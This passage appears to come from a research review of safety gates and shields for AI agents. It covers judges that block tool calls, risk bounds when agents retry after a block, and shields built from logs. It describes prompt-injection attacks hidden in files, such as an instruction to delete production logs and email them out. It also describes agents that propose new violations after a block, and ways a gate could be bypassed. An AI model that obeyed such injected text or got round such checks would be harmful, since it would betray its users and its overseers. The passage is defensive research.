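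That resemblance can break down because the agent responds to the gate. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a gate. After a block, one stops and the other may propose a new violation. A gate that must prevent all harm has to block the second agent again, and some of the actions it blocks will be legitimate. Testing the agents without a gate cannot reveal this difference in how many legitimate actions would be blocked.

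A gate can therefore benefit from keeping a record of what it has blocked. In another of Ray's models, the agent gets one retry after a block, and the judge gives all retries the same score. A retry is a violation 60 per cent of the time if the first proposal scored high, but only 2 per cent if it scored low. With total risk limited to 5 per cent, the best gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 legitimate proposals per episode. The best gate that uses only the current score and step number blocks 0.86, and one with fixed score thresholds blocks 1.14.

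Ray also ran a 7-billion-parameter language model as an agent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads. The same model served as the judge in one set of runs, and a smaller model in another.

| Judge | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed | Tool calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 25.4% | 0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 24.3% | 12% |
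| 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 18.0% | 78% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, this judge cut the completion rate from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The two judges used different thresholds, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of model size.

In a paired rerun of 389 episodes with the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Some of those 5 could be ordinary variation, because the number of successful attacks without a gate changed from 45 to 38 between two runs of the same tasks. They are therefore not proof that blocking can divert an agent into a new attack, although Ray treats them as such.

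### Why the whole admitted set must be sound

A judge with a low error rate on each proposal can still fail often if the agent keeps trying. Suppose the judge wrongly admits an unsafe action with probability 0.01, and an agent proposes fifty unsafe actions. If the errors are independent, the judge rejects all fifty with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. At least one gets through with probability of about 0.395, and an agent that carries out the first admitted action will then cause harm. Even an agent with no malicious intent may make repeated proposals, because many planners routinely generate several candidates or try again after a rejection.

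The exact figure depends on whether the gate's errors are independent. The chance would stay at 1 per cent if the errors always occurred together, and would be 50 per cent if no two ever did. An operator who doesn't know how the errors are related can rely only on the 50 per cent figure.

Wan and colleagues consider the set of all actions that the gate would admit at a given moment. They call an action viable if it keeps to the safety rule and leaves a certified fallback able to take over. The gate fails if it admits even one nonviable action. The probability of this failure equals the highest probability with which any agent could take a nonviable action. No agent can exceed the failure probability, because agents can take only admitted actions. An agent that knows the true state reaches it by choosing a nonviable action whenever the gate admits one.

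Over a whole task, the probability of breaking the safety rule is at most the sum of each decision's failure probability plus the probability that the design-time safety case is wrong. With 20 decisions at 0.1 per cent each and 0.5 per cent for the safety case, the bound is 2.5 per cent. The bound stays the same if the operator replaces the agent halfway through. It fails if the agent can bypass the gate, for example if the gate skips its check whenever the agent reports high confidence.

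Wan and colleagues suggest building such a gate by estimating a region that contains the true state and admitting only actions that are viable everywhere in it. If the region contains the true state throughout the task with probability 0.99, the gate's errors add at most one percentage point to the total risk, whether the agent proposes one action or fifty. A judge that scores each proposal separately does not provide a bound that is independent of the number of proposals. In Ray's certificate, every retry counts as another of the H proposals.

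The gate also cannot resolve what it cannot observe. Suppose an agent wants to email a file to an address that may belong to a colleague or to an impostor. Let a be the probability that the gate makes an error in the impostor case, b the probability that it blocks the email in the colleague case, and d the total variation distance between what it observes in the two cases. This distance is 0 if the observations are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that

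a + b + d ≥ 1

If the two cases look the same to the gate, a gate that lets through at most 1 per cent of emails to impostors must block at least 99 per cent of emails to colleagues. With d = 0.9, it must still block at least 9 per cent. The designer can avoid this dilemma by ruling out impostors, for instance with a verified address book, or by limiting the agent to actions that are safe in both cases, such as asking the user.

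### A shield from logged episodes

Baheri and Wei reduce an agent's long transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write and whether the user has confirmed the change. Each combination of answers is a state of an MDP. The actions are types of tool call, plus a halt that hands control to a person. Engineers also list the possible next states for each action. The program then does the following:

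1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the logs and puts a margin of error around each estimate.
2. It computes the worst-case probability of harm over all agents and all transition probabilities within the margins.
3. If the result exceeds the budget, it forbids one action in one state and computes again. It prefers to forbid actions that reduce the risk a lot and that the task rarely needs.

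For an action with k possible outcomes, n logged uses and R uncertain state–action pairs in total, the margin is

β = √( (2/n) ln( (2ᵏ − 2) R / δ ) )

where 1 − δ is the confidence. The worst case moves up to β/2 of the probability from the least harmful outcomes to the most harmful one. In the file store, writing and deleting are the only uncertain actions, and each has two outcomes. If 2 per cent of 10,000 logged writes caused harm, the worst case at 95 per cent confidence is 3.5 per cent per write. Two writes then carry a risk of up to 6.8 per cent, which exceeds the budget of 5 per cent. With 100,000 logged writes and the same harm rate, the bound for two writes is 4.9 per cent, and the shield can permit them.

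If the logs contain too few uses of an action, the program assumes the worst outcome listed for that action. The shield can therefore guard against harm that never appears in the logs, if the engineers listed it as possible.

The first test used a seven-by-seven grid with an unsafe block of nine cells in the middle. Moves went astray 16 per cent of the time, and an episode lasted 16 steps. A shield built from 12,000 logged episodes with a budget of 10 per cent had a certified risk of 7.2 per cent but a true worst-case risk of only 0.9 per cent. For the same shield, the certified risk fell from 18.9 per cent with 3,000 episodes to 2.3 per cent with 120,000.

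The shield forbade 50.5 per cent of the state–action pairs, partly because the method fixes the number of observations, n, for each pair in advance and discards any further data. Without this rule, n could depend on the outcomes observed, because the logged agent chose its next action in response to what had happened. If the method could have used all the data, the shield would have forbidden only 25.5 per cent.

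The second environment was a simulated file system in which the agent had to obtain confirmation before changing a production file. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never approached the dangerous action sequences. One shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact and certified zero risk, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The shield of Baheri and Wei forbade only 4 of the 96 pairs (4.2 per cent), and the adversary caused no harm. A simpler rule that forbade every pair with fewer than ten observations was also safe but forbade 80.2 per cent of the pairs.

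They then put the same shield in front of seven controllers: the scripted agent and three language models, with each model run at two levels of randomness. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent across the controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, which puts the average unsafe rate below 0.29 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

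Without the shield, 31 of 39 attacks succeeded against the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. The shield blocked the deletion in all 39, and the model still completed 55.3 per cent of its tasks, the same as without it. The shield raised the completion rate of the model with 3 billion parameters from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. This model tended to change file permissions before requesting confirmation. When the shield blocked that step and let it try again, it requested confirmation.

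Retries do not weaken this certificate, because the list of permitted actions for each state is fixed before the agent proposes anything. The 5 per cent chance of error applies to the logs as a whole, so it does not grow with the number of proposals.

The weak point is the assumption that the chosen facts capture everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei allow for small departures from this assumption. If a pair's transition probabilities can differ by a total of η depending on earlier events, the bound rises by up to Tη/2 over T actions. With ten actions, as in the file system, an η of 0.01 can add 5 percentage points, the entire budget in that test. A statistical check of the logs found no such dependence in either environment. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, the check detected dependence in four of the seven pairs it could test.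 It cannot rule out dependence in pairs that the logs rarely contain.

The file system also needed no semantic judge, because a program can look up whether an agent has permission to write. No such lookup exists for whether an email contains private data. If a classifier made that judgement and missed a leak, the record would still show a safe state, and the certificate would limit only the leaks that the classifier recognised.
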